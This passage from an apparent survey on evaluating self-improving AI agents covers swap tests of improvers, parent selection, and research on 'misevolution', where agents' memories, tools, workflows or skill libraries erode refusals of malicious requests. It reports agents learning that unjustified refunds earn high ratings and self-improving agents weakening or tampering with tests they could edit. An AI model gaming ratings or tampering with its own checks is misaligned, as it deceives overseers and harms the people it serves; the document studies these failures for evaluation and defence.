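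This would filter out candidates that won through one lucky run, but it cannot detect a skill that works only on tasks like those in the validation set. In the 50-run experiment, the SkillBoost skill beat the baseline in 43 runs on the similar episode but failed in 48 on the shifted one. A few runs on shifted episodes would have revealed the problem, whereas more runs on similar episodes would have made the skill look more trustworthy.

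## Whether the agent has become better at improving itself

A good acceptance rule keeps harmful changes out, but it does not improve the next proposal. Testing whether the agent has become better at improving itself requires a different experiment from testing whether it has become better at its tasks.

A coding agent could become much better at writing patches without becoming any better at deciding which changes to make to itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) argues that a rising coding score also demonstrates a capacity for further self-improvement, because an agent improves itself by editing its own code repository. Both tasks do involve editing code, but a benchmark task comes with a report of what is wrong and tests that show whether the patch works. An agent that edits itself has to work out what is worth changing, and the effect of its choice shows up only in the scores of later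 versions.

### Why one run cannot separate the agent from its improver

Let g(s, I) be the average audited gain when improver I works on an agent in state s with a fixed budget, where the state is everything in the agent except the improver. A later improver is better than an earlier one at s if its g is higher there. But a run measures g only for the states it visits, each paired with the improver the agent had at the time.

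Chen and colleagues give an example in which the loop starts at state A with its earlier improver and later reaches state B with a changed one.

| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| State A | gains 0.1 | never observed |
| State B | never observed | gains 0.8 |

In the example, the earlier improver gains 0.1 from state A and the later one gains 0.8 from state B. The two are equally good, and the gains differ by 0.7 only because B is easier for any improver to improve. The same two observations would also fit a later improver that is better, gaining 0.8 from either state, or one that is worse, if the earlier improver would have gained 0.9 from B. Comparing only states with equal scores doesn't help, because A and B both score zero.

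Running the loop again doesn't isolate the improver's effect either. Chen and colleagues prove that if the agent's state always determines its improver, no number of runs from any starting points can identify that effect, because each state only ever appears with one improver. Real loops can be a little looser, since chance may leave two runs with the same state but different improvers. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to the strict case.

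### The swap test

The way out is to observe one of the missing cells, by giving an improver a state that it did not come with. A swap test does this directly:

1. Save the improver as it was at an early point and at a late point in the run.
2. Choose a starting agent and make an identical copy for each improver.
3. Give both improvers the same budget, stated in a unit such as tokens or dollars, and let each produce successors.
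4. Repeat this several times, because a single pair of successors may differ by luck.
5. Audit the successors on tasks that neither improver used, and report the difference with its uncertainty.

When the agent and its improver are the same program, versions 1 and 50 can each edit a separate copy of version 1.

Chen and colleagues describe a test of this kind on a system called MetaRSI. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy of a released system, and an updated improver added 7.2 points to another copy with the same budget. The improver's own gain is the 2.3-point difference. The 7.2 points alone would only show that the updated improver can make a better agent, which the original could do too.

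The copies must differ only in the improver, and this is easy to get wrong. In SwarmRSI, another system in the census, the later improver came with research notes that contained parts of solutions, which gave it a head start on the new tasks. HyperAgents is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the procedure for proposing changes can itself be edited. One of its experiments moved the improver to a new setting together with the agent it had been improving. Chen and colleagues therefore counted neither as a swap test.

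The part of the improver that the evaluator has to freeze depends on where the improver keeps its knowledge. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends restoring an earlier memory snapshot if the improver retrieves knowledge from memory, or earlier code or prompts if its knowledge is there, while keeping the base model, tools and budget the same. If the improver has learned by changing its weights, the equivalent is restoring an earlier checkpoint.

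The same paper proposes a further test of whether a better improver is also better at revising itself. The updated improver receives new repair records and proposes its own next revision. The evaluator compares the result with the unrevised improver and with a control revision, which the same improver proposes with its earlier knowledge frozen. This works if the evaluator can withhold what the improver learned without changing the rest of it. When that knowledge is in the weights, restoring the old checkpoint also changes the improver doing the revising, so the paper concludes that this case needs its own control.

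### Comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one

The Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents papers instead compare whole runs in which the improver evolves with runs in which it is frozen. This is the right experiment for a developer deciding whether to keep the improver editable. But the two kinds of run soon produce different agents, so any difference in their later gains may again come from the agents being improved as well as from the improvers.

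An invented case shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose these are the true gains:

| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| State B | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The loop spends one round with the agent in state A and the next with it in state B. An evolving improver gains 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while the earlier improver, kept frozen, gains 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so letting the improver change added 0.2. In swap tests, however, the earlier improver gains 0.2 more at A and the later one gains 0.2 more at B, so the average difference is zero. The improver adapted to the agent's current state but did not get better in general.

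Chen and colleagues ask authors to say whether a swap test's result is for a single starting agent or an average over a stated set. A test that starts only from the first version of the agent could miss an improver that has specialised in improving later versions.

### What two early swap tests found

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), is an early example. It starts with a short program that calls a language model to improve other programs, then applies this program to itself. Its developers tested the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks with the same initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Those models are now several generations old, but the benefit of a better improver depended on which model ran it, so the result of a swap test with one model may not hold for another.

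AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for machine learning, algorithm design or agent harnesses, within a fixed dollar budget per task. In the outer loop, an agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite if it raises the average score of the research agent's solutions on private data that the research agent never sees.

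In an eight-day run, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. However, this human-built agent also did the rewriting throughout the run. The improver stayed fixed while the agent it rewrote got better, so the run is no evidence that the agent became better at improving itself.

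The researchers therefore ran an "ignition test". They put version 47, the best agent found in the first 50 steps, in the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting with version 47 as the agent to be improved. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Runs with version 47 in the outer loop got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They conclude only that version 47 was not obviously worse at improving the agent.

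The test had limits besides the number of runs. The final grades are the loop's own selection scores, so they are development scores rather than audit results. Selection noise should inflate both grades by a similar amount, since both runs had the same number of steps. A ceiling on the grades may be a bigger problem. The original run had already reached 0.778, and if grades much above 0.78 are hard to reach with this model and budget, a good improver and a mediocre one would get similar grades. Starting both from the weaker first version would have left more room for a difference.

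Version 47 outscored the human-built agent as a researcher on some tasks. In a comparison of four agents on four held-out benchmarks, it scored highest on two, one in machine learning and one in weather forecasting. The ignition test showed no sign that this skill had made it better at producing successors, but the test was so small that it could easily have missed a real advantage.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

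A loop that keeps an archive has to choose which version to build on long before anyone can run a swap test. Most loops favour versions with high scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) instead estimates an agent's potential for further improvement by combining the performance of its descendants. This measure is called clade metaproductivity, after the biological term for an ancestor and all of its descendants.

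Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the estimator in a form that is easy to follow. For each agent, add up the tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved (S) and failed (F). Then draw a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ × (1 + S), κ × (1 + F))

and build on the agent with the highest draw. The distribution centres on roughly the clade's success rate and narrows as results accumulate. A larger κ also narrows it, so that the loop takes fewer chances on clades with poor or scanty results.

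Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solve 6 and 4. Agent Y solves 8 of 20, and its children solve 13 and 15. X has the higher score of its own, 60% to 40%, but Y's clade, which includes its children, leads X's by 36 of 60 to 22 of 60. With κ = 1, X would get the higher draw only about one time in 200.

The loop also divides its budget between testing existing agents and creating new ones. It creates a new agent whenever Nᵅ is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of task attempts so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 and 100 attempts, Nᵅ is about 16, so the loop would create a new agent if the archive held 15 agents but would run more tests first if it held 20.

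The case for this measure is that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants perform. Chen and colleagues cite the Huxley-Gödel paper for this divergence in self-modifying coding agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also credits the paper with the theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a loop that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could simulate the Gödel Machine, a hypothetical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. A real loop has to estimate clade metaproductivity from a limited number of task attempts.

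The clade score has drawbacks as a measure of skill at improvement. It records how good the descendants are, not how much they gained. An agent at 60% whose children all score 58% has a higher clade score than an agent at 30% whose children score 50%, although only the second agent produced improvements. The clade score of an agent with no children reflects only its own results. The original identification problem also remains. Each agent in this family edits its own code, so a strong clade may mean that the founder was a good editor or that its code was easy to improve.

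The clade's results are also development scores. Chen and colleagues report that, in experiments by Liu and colleagues, an agent evolved by the Huxley-Gödel method lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark outside the search. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method against it, which gained 10.0 points, so someone else should repeat the comparison. The result does show that building on productive clades doesn't protect against overfitting to the tasks the loop uses to judge them.

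### Which version has the most room to improve

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether current scores identify the best version to build on. It reversed the swap test by keeping the improver fixed and varying the starting agent.

They had evolved agents with four methods on two benchmarks, a set of customer-service tasks at a simulated bank and Terminal-Bench 2. They used two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex. The loop could edit MiniSWE's source code, but in Codex it could change only prompts, skills and other outer parts. This gave four pools of four agents each. Each agent was then the parent of three new versions, all made by the same procedure for analysing failures and proposing changes. A parent's potential was the average test score of its three children minus the parent's own score.

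Three of the methods choose a parent by its score on training or validation tasks. The table shows how often these rules, on average, chose the parent with the greatest potential. A random choice would find it 25% of the time.

| Tasks | Harness | Best parent chosen | Average gain from the best parent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE | 17.5% | −2.0 |
| Banking | Codex | 8.8% | +19.6 |
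| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniSWE | 59.5% | +4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex | 55.7% | +1.5 |

Current scores were worse than chance on the banking tasks and much better than chance on the coding tasks. The parent with the highest test score did not have the greatest potential in any of the four pools.

With only four pools, neither finding is secure. If potential had nothing to do with test scores, there would still be about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that the top scorer didn't have the highest potential in any of the four pools. The measure is also biased against high scorers because it subtracts the parent's own score. If a parent scored high by luck, its children's gains look smaller than they really are.

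The percentages are also coarser than they appear. Each averages the results of three selection rules, one of which always picks the parent with the highest validation score. Unless there is a tie, that rule is either right or wrong, and being right adds 33 points to the average. It was probably right in both coding pools. Without that one correct pick, the 59.5% would have been about 26%, which is close to chance.

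Judging by the spread between repeated tests of these agents, a parent's test score has a standard error of 2 points or more, so a parent that leads with a gain of 1.5 points may not be the best one. Only the 19.6-point gain is far larger than this error.

The result in the last column of the table is firmer. The same improvement procedure produced results ranging from a large gain to a loss, depending on the starting agent and setting, even with the most promising parent in each pool. Chen and colleagues' two-state example shows the same pattern. If a run happened to move from a state where improvement is hard to one where it is easy, the agent would appear to be rapidly getting better at improving itself.

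Despite this finding, Wang and colleagues' improved method, AGE, still chooses the version with the highest validation score as the parent. If versions tie, it picks the one that has lost the fewest tasks the first version could do. AGE had the highest average success rate in all four settings, but it also changed how the loop diagnoses failures, proposes edits and accepts them, so the result does not show how much the selection rule contributed.

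### The best descendant and all the others

An improver's success also depends on which of its descendants the evaluator counts. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster to HyperAgents. Before the loop tests a proposed change, the forecaster predicts the outcome on each task. If the predicted score is below the parent's, the agent gets one chance to revise the change. The agent also periodically rewrites the forecaster based on its past errors, and the loop adopts the new version only if it predicts the next batch of results better than the old one.

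The main measure is the area under the best-so-far curve, calculated by averaging the highest descendant score available before each generation, starting from zero.

On coding exercises from Polyglot, the area over 40 generations was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it, an increase of 46%. When both methods used the same number of tokens, the advantage was 10.9%, so most of the lead per generation came from extra computation. With the forecaster, the selected agents solved 13.25 percentage points more of the 166 held-out tasks than the first version did, compared with 5.42 points more without it. Each figure is the median of five runs.

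An improver scores well on a best-so-far measure if it finds one good agent early. The measure doesn't distinguish an improver that usually proposes good changes from one that succeeded once, as this invented pair shows.

| Improver | Scores of five successive descendants | Area | Average of all descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 40, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 32 | 24 |
| Dependable | 40, 39, 38, 39, 40 | 32 | 39.2 |

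Someone who wants a single finished agent can ignore the failed descendants, apart from their cost. But they matter when judging the improver, because every descendant is a sample of its work and the best one is partly due to luck. An average can also mislead, because an improver that takes large risks may produce many failures and also the best agent. An evaluator who reports both the average and the best result can see which kind of improver it is. Evaluators should also compare each descendant with its own parent, so that an improver doesn't get credit for starting from good agents.

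Two other experiments by Xie and colleagues come closer to testing the improver itself. In one, they took a forecaster that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics and used it in a loop for grading maths answers. The control loop started with identical agents but a new forecaster. The loop with the experienced forecaster evolved better. This swap test of one part of the improver shows that the forecaster had learned something useful beyond the agents it had evolved alongside.

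In the other test, they compared each rewritten forecaster with its predecessor on the same later changes. The new one was more accurate in 19 of 28 comparisons. If rewriting made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about 4% of the time, and the true figure is probably higher because several comparisons come from the same run. Still, a test like this takes little extra computation because it reuses results the loop has already produced. However, better forecasts make the agent better at improving itself only if it can use them to write better changes.

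### The gain after the next update

*Third Eye* studies language models that train on their own corrected answers. It follows every candidate for one more generation, including those the loop would not have chosen. Dutta and colleagues trained each of a run's three candidates on two verified corrections. Each candidate then wrote its own corrections and went through a second update, three separate times. Across five models, this came to 64 runs, 192 candidates and 576 second updates.

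Each version's score was its average change from its parent across three kinds of test: the task it trained on, a related set of problems, and general knowledge. The chosen candidates in the main comparison lost nothing with the first update but about 1.8 points with the second. The result for one further model, Qwen3-8B, was unclear. It lost 0.68 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.91 to a gain of 0.63.

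The second update mainly damaged the abilities that the training was supposed to build. This table shows the change it caused, in points.

| Model | Trained task | Related problems | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.45 | −3.88 | −0.01 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −6.46 | −6.00 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.30 | −2.38 | −0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.74 | +0.79 | −0.37 |

A safeguard that checked only for lost general knowledge would have missed nearly all of this. Some of the loss may come from how the answers were formatted. On school maths problems, the grading program could not extract a number from 4.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers after the first update and 10.2% after the second.

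The training procedure never changed, but each model wrote its own training examples, so part of the improver changed along with the model. Dutta and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model and its examples by filling in all four cells of the table, training both the original model and the once-updated model on corrections written by each. The updated model did 0.47 points worse than the original with the original's corrections and 1.10 points worse with its own. Both intervals run from a loss of more than 3 points to a gain of more than 1.5, so the experiment, with 16 parent models, could not establish whether the model or its examples were at fault. It does show that the missing cells can be filled when the improver's contribution is as easy to transfer between models as a set of training examples.

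*Third Eye* also scores the option of not updating, which leaves the parent's score unchanged. Dutta and colleagues tested a cautious rule that accepted a candidate only if it had improved on the trained task and lost nothing on the other two kinds of test. The rule accepted 21.9% of the chosen candidates. It avoided most of the harm but showed no benefit over never updating, scoring 0.27 points lower (95% interval: 0.80 lower to 0.21 higher).

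A swap test also needs the untouched starting agent as a third arm. Both improvers may make the agent worse, as even the best parent's offspring did in one of the banking pools, and the one that does less damage would then win. The third arm requires only one more audit and lets the evaluator check whether the better improver is worth running.

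## Safety that worsens while task scores rise

An agent can get better at its tasks and at improving itself while becoming more willing to do something dangerous. Task scores don't show this because they leave out requests the agent should refuse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines misevolution as self-evolution that takes an unintended course and leads to undesirable or harmful results. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent's own updates can make it less safe even when all its work has been harmless.

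### Four routes to misevolution

An agent can misevolve through changes to its model's weights, its memory, its tools or its workflow, which is the sequence of steps and model calls it follows. Shao and colleagues applied existing methods for improving agents and measured safety after each kind of change.

| Route | How the agent evolved | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B trained on coding tasks it had invented | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over 62.75% | 59.5% |
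| Memory | A coding agent stored strategies from software repairs | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents made a tool for one task and reused it in another | Unsafe behaviour in the second task, average of eight models | No comparison | 65.5% |
| Workflow | An automatic search redesigned a coding agent's steps | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

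The first row gives only a lower limit for the starting rate. Extra safety training later raised the evolved model's rate to 62.75%, still below its starting rate. All the self-trained models became less safe, although their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers repeated the training for 200 steps, tested safety every 10 steps, and found that it declined gradually. In a separate experiment, an agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training, but did neither afterwards.

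In the memory experiment, the agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds, with no change to its model's weights. Of 160 requests for malicious code, it refused 159 before evolving and 87 afterwards. After evolving, it fully complied with 33, and the other 40 responses were neither refusals nor full compliance. However, the stored strategies came with a new instruction to use them to help complete the current task, which might have reduced refusals whatever the strategies contained. Giving the agent the same instruction with unrelated strategies would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the strategies.

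A second memory experiment simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

This collapse may not have been spontaneous. The paper's evaluator prompt for these simulations describes a customer who gives a high score only if a sales agent lies about a product. If a similar prompt produced the ratings for refunds, the simulation itself rewarded misconduct. The researchers also wrote short memories in which questionable actions had led to good results, and gave them to seven models. The models then behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without a memory. This shows how readily models follow a misleading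 record, but the test did not measure how often an agent would build one.

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a reusable tool, and in the second, careless use of the tool could cause a security problem. In 34.5% of cases on average, the tool was flawed. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. Only a flawed tool carries a problem into later tasks. To find out whether reuse makes agents less safe, an evaluator would have to compare agents that reuse tools with agents that write new code for the second task.

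The workflow experiment shows most directly how a search for better task performance can reduce safety. The search ran for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the workflow that scored best on a programming benchmark. This workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model combine or choose among them. That step tended to favour the most detailed answer, and a refusal is rarely the most detailed answer to a harmful request.

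A rough calculation shows this could account for most of the drop. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step chose a refusal only when all three attempts refused, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests. The measured rate was 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so other changes to the workflow may also have contributed.

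### Harmless memories and repeated safety tests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied memory in more detail in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, and the model weights stayed fixed. In a simulated household, an agent learned from 269 ordinary tasks, and the researchers then tested it on 269 hazardous instructions. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful instructions that the agent carried out, as judged by GPT-4o.

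An agent that learned offline started with a memory built from all the harmless tasks, while one that learned online added to its memory as it worked. As a control, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table gives attack success rates (%) in the household environment.

| Model | Before learning | After offline learning | After online learning | Longer instructions, no memories |
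|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

A score near 25% on 269 instructions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the small rises for Qwen3-235B could be due to chance. The overall pattern could not be, because offline learning raised attack success for all seven models on each of three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which has 100 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, online learning raised attack success by 5 points (Claude) to 16 points (DeepSeek), while longer instructions raised it by at most 3 points.

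The control makes prompt length an unlikely cause, but it was not neutral. GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions and could add clarifications and constraints, which may have made the agents more careful. Memories of the same length from unrelated tasks would have been a better comparison. Retrieval results also suggest that the memories were the cause. In the household, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries at a time did worse than agents that retrieved one or three, although each entry was harmless.

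Zhao and colleagues argue that the memories cover how to complete tasks but not when to stop. A lesson about finding an object before switching it on is good advice, but it also helps an agent follow an instruction to pour water over an electrical device.

Attack success can also rise because the agent has become more competent. Human annotators examined the cases in which adding memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly fixed the agent's output format, so it could finish a task that formatting errors had blocked. The earlier responses in these cases were safe because of those errors rather than caution. Refusal rates, like those in the malicious-code tests, are a better measure of willingness because an incompetent attempt doesn't count as a refusal.

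During online learning, the researchers repeated the household safety test every 20 steps. For all seven models, attack success rose early, then levelled off, and never returned to its starting level. A single test at the end would have detected a similar increase but could not have shown that most of it came early. Because of this timing, the agents were less safe for most of the run, and stopping the run sooner would have prevented little of the increase.

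In a longer experiment, an agent with Qwen3-32B learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. The success rate of attacks on it, measured on 657 test cases, rose from about 52% to just over 55% and did not fall back. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the first and last scores alone would be weak evidence of a change. The scores in between make it less likely that the last score was high by chance, but the first may have been low by chance, which a no-update baseline would help to reveal.

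### Harm that a skill library carries forward

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful behaviour survives when an agent passes on only the skills it has written. In each episode, an agent completed three cycles, each with three malicious practice tasks followed by three related harmless ones. It could update its skill library after every three tasks. The researchers then discarded its conversations, files and other memory, and gave the final library to a fresh agent, which attempted three harmless probes and could not change the library.

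An attacker supplies some of the experience through the malicious tasks, so this is not a pure case of misevolution. But the attacker cannot edit the library, so a one-off harmful instruction becomes a lasting skill only through the agent's own update procedure.

The main experiment compared five methods of writing skills with a no-update baseline ("No evolution" in the table). It used four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all with the same language model. Each combination of method and harness ran for 25 episodes. The table gives percentages averaged across the four harnesses.

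| Method | Harmful actions on harmless practice tasks | Probes that retrieved an unsafe skill | Harmful actions on probes | Probes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| EvoSkill | 23.8 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 54.7 |
| AutoSkill | 12.6 | 42.7 | 19.3 | 68.0 |
| SkillsVote | 7.2 | 28.0 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| SkillClaw | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| SkillOpt | 0.6 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 41.7 |

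AutoSkill has the highest task score of these methods. It doubled the share of probes that the agent completed, but the agent also did something harmful on almost a fifth of them. Completion can rise without such harm. SkillOpt raised it by 9 points, and the agent did nothing harmful on any probe.

The benchmark's feedback made unsafe learning more likely because it counted a malicious task as a success if the agent achieved the harmful goal. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it treated refusals of malicious tasks as problems to fix. This setup resembles a deployment in which the people who ask for harmful work are pleased to get it. It is a reasonable stress test, but the harm rates would probably be lower if the feedback penalised harmful actions.

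Only the library passed to the fresh agent, so if that agent does clearly more harm than the no-evolution reference, the added harm must have come through the library. This is good evidence of lasting harm, but it doesn't show when the harm arose, since an unsafe skill from the first update and one from the last can produce the same final library. Finding out when requires saved versions of the library or safety tests during practice. The test also can't detect harm stored elsewhere, such as in the agent's other memory.

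A skill library can be unsafe even when the agent acts harmlessly on every probe. In all 21 evolved combinations (the twenty in the table and Hermes with its own built-in method), a model judge found that the agent had written at least one unsafe skill. The fresh agent retrieved such a skill in 19 combinations and acted harmfully in 15. In two of those 15, it acted harmfully on only one of 75 probes, no more often than the unchanged OpenClaw agent. Different probes might still have triggered the unsafe skills in the six combinations where the agent did not act harmfully.

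The judge also seems to have missed some unsafe skills. With EvoSkill in Codex, the agent acted harmfully on 19 of the 75 probes, but only ten probes led it to retrieve a skill that the judge had rated unsafe. At least nine harmful actions therefore happened without a flagged skill, so removing only the flagged skills would not have prevented them all.

A further experiment with two of the combinations varied the number of malicious practice tasks. The agents acted harmfully on 16.0% of the probes after no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three, and 41.3% after nine. The share of probes completed also rose, from 30.0% to 55.3% and then 56.7%.

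Mao and colleagues emphasise how much harm only three malicious tasks can add. The 16.0% is just as interesting, because the same two harnesses without evolution produced no harmful actions in the main experiment. Learning from harmless tasks alone may therefore have made the agents less safe, as it did in the household. However, results seem to vary a good deal between runs. After nine malicious tasks, the same two combinations took harmful actions on an average of 24% of probes in the main experiment, compared with 41.3% in this one. If the two experiments had the same design, the variation between runs is almost as large as the effect of the first three malicious tasks.

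### Lasting harm and harm along the way

A harmful tendency that survives to the end of the run can show up in a final safety test. The same test cannot show how many harmful actions the agent has already taken. Let rₜ be the probability that the agent at step t carries out a harmful request, and nₜ the number of such requests it receives at that step. Then

expected harmful actions = Σ nₜ × rₜ, summed over the whole run

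A final safety test measures only the last r. This table compares four invented histories of an agent that receives one harmful request at each of 240 steps.

| How the probability changed | Expected harmful actions | Final safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at 20% | 48 | 20% |
| Rose from 20% to 30% after step 20 | 70 | 30% |
| Rose from 20% to 30% after step 220 | 50 | 30% |
| Rose to 30% after step 20, returned to 20% after step 220 | 68 | 20% |

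The final test cannot distinguish an early rise from a late one. It also gives the same result for the agent that became unsafe and then recovered as for the one that never changed, even though the recovered agent took 20 more harmful actions.

Mao and colleagues found a real example when they varied the timing of the malicious practice tasks. Early exposure led to harmful actions on 40.7% of the harmless practice tasks, while late exposure did so on 19.8%. If both schedules used the usual 450 harmless tasks across the two combinations, the difference is about 94 tasks. Yet the final libraries led to similar rates of harm on the probes.

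Part of this difference comes from the design, because an unsafe skill written early can affect more later tasks. The same is true in deployment, where the harm from an unsafe update depends on how long the agent keeps using it. In the customer-service simulation, removing the faulty lesson at round 100 would have prevented later mistakes but would not have recovered the refunds the company had already paid.

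Repeated safety tests would reveal such a period, but they cannot count the harmful actions either, because they estimate r on a fixed set of test requests, while n depends on what users ask for. To measure harm along the way, an operator also needs a record of the agent's real actions.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit published runs of five self-improving systems. The integrity violations the model flagged often remained in the lineage of the best agent.

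### Mitigations and their cost in task performance

The simplest mitigations change an instruction. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference only and to make its own decision, it refused 66.9% of requests for malicious code, up from 54.4%. Adding a safety reminder to the last step of the evolved workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Each change recovered only about a quarter of the refusals that evolution had removed.

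Warnings made a bigger difference when agents considered adopting software from outside. The researchers inserted malicious code into 371 samples made from popular software projects and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. An agent with Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of the time without a warning and 69.0% of the time when its instructions told it to check for safety first. In this test, the danger comes from an attacker rather than from the agent's own learning. A full test would also include harmless projects, because an agent that refused everything would score 100% on this one.

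In the household and web experiments, Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. When these memories recorded the agent carrying out the tasks, attack success kept rising. When they recorded refusals, or a mixture of the two, attack success rose much less, but the agents also began to refuse harmless tasks and completed fewer of them.

Mao and colleagues designed SafeEvolve, a safeguard that works on the skill library itself. A model looks for unsafe instructions in each new skill, and a second model deletes them without adding anything. When the agent later acts harmfully, the system notes this in the records of the skills the agent had retrieved. The system favours skills that have been useful and carry little risk, and retires those that become too risky or are of little use.

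The researchers compared SafeEvolve in OpenClaw with two other safeguards and with a rule that manages skills only by their usefulness. The table shows percentages averaged across AutoSkill and EvoSkill.

| Safeguard | Harmful actions on probes | Harmless practice tasks completed | Probes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 58.4 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness rule | 8.0 | 65.1 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
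| ClawKeeper | 7.3 | 71.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 58.0 | 40.7 |

The paper's summary reports that SafeEvolve lowered performance by 0.4 points, but that figure covers only harmless practice tasks. On the fresh probes, the agent's completion rate was 12.7 points lower than with no safeguard. SecureClaw allowed only one more harmful probe out of 150 than SafeEvolve did (seven compared with six), and its agents completed 29 more probes. SafeEvolve was much better at preventing agents from retrieving unsafe skills, which happened on 8.7% of probes, compared with 24.7% for SecureClaw.

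The ranking is uncertain. The usefulness rule takes no account of safety, yet it cut harmful probes from 28% to zero with EvoSkill. With AutoSkill, they rose slightly, from 14.7% to 16.0%. Repeated runs would show whether the rule helps only one of the two methods.

SafeEvolve seems to reduce task completion mostly by retiring skills. Without skill retirement, agents acted harmfully on eight of the 150 probes instead of six, but completed 91 tasks instead of 61. Whether preventing two harmful actions justifies losing 30 completed tasks depends on how serious the actions are, which these counts do not measure.

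## Designing a process evaluation

Few evaluators have the resources to measure task success, retention, cost and safety after every update of every run, so they have to decide what to hold fixed, when to test, which abilities to test and how many times to repeat the whole experiment.

### What to freeze

Keeping the model and its tools constant, as Lin and colleagues do, isolates the effect of the saved memories or skills, but the result may hold only for that model. Shah and Kathrotia used two methods to evolve harnesses for Gemini 3.8 Flash, then ran the harnesses unchanged with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. One method rewrote the whole harness freely. The other changed one module at a time, and each change had to pass validation and stay within a token limit. The table shows results on 40 held-out software repairs.

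| Harness | Solved with Flash | Tokens per task | Solved with Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 115,000 | 4 | 140,000 |
| Free rewrite | 17 | 452,000 | 12 | 285,000 |
| One module at a time | 16 | 47,000 | 15 | 65,000 |

The two evolved harnesses swap ranks with the second model, although the gaps of one and three tasks could both be due to chance. Testing a second model at only the first and last checkpoints could show, with few extra runs, whether a gain depends on the model.

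Tests on read-only copies of the agent's state measure only what the agent already knows. To measure how fast it adapts, an evaluator can make a writable copy of each checkpoint, let the copy learn from a few tasks, test it and then discard it. Self-improving agents have weakened tests that they were able to edit, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping test suites, grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach.

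### When to test

In the main run of *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, the success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks was 17% for the first agent, 47% for version 9, 27% for version 13 and 53% for version 14. The gain over the first agent would have been 10 points if the run had stopped at version 13 and 36 points if it had stopped at version 14.

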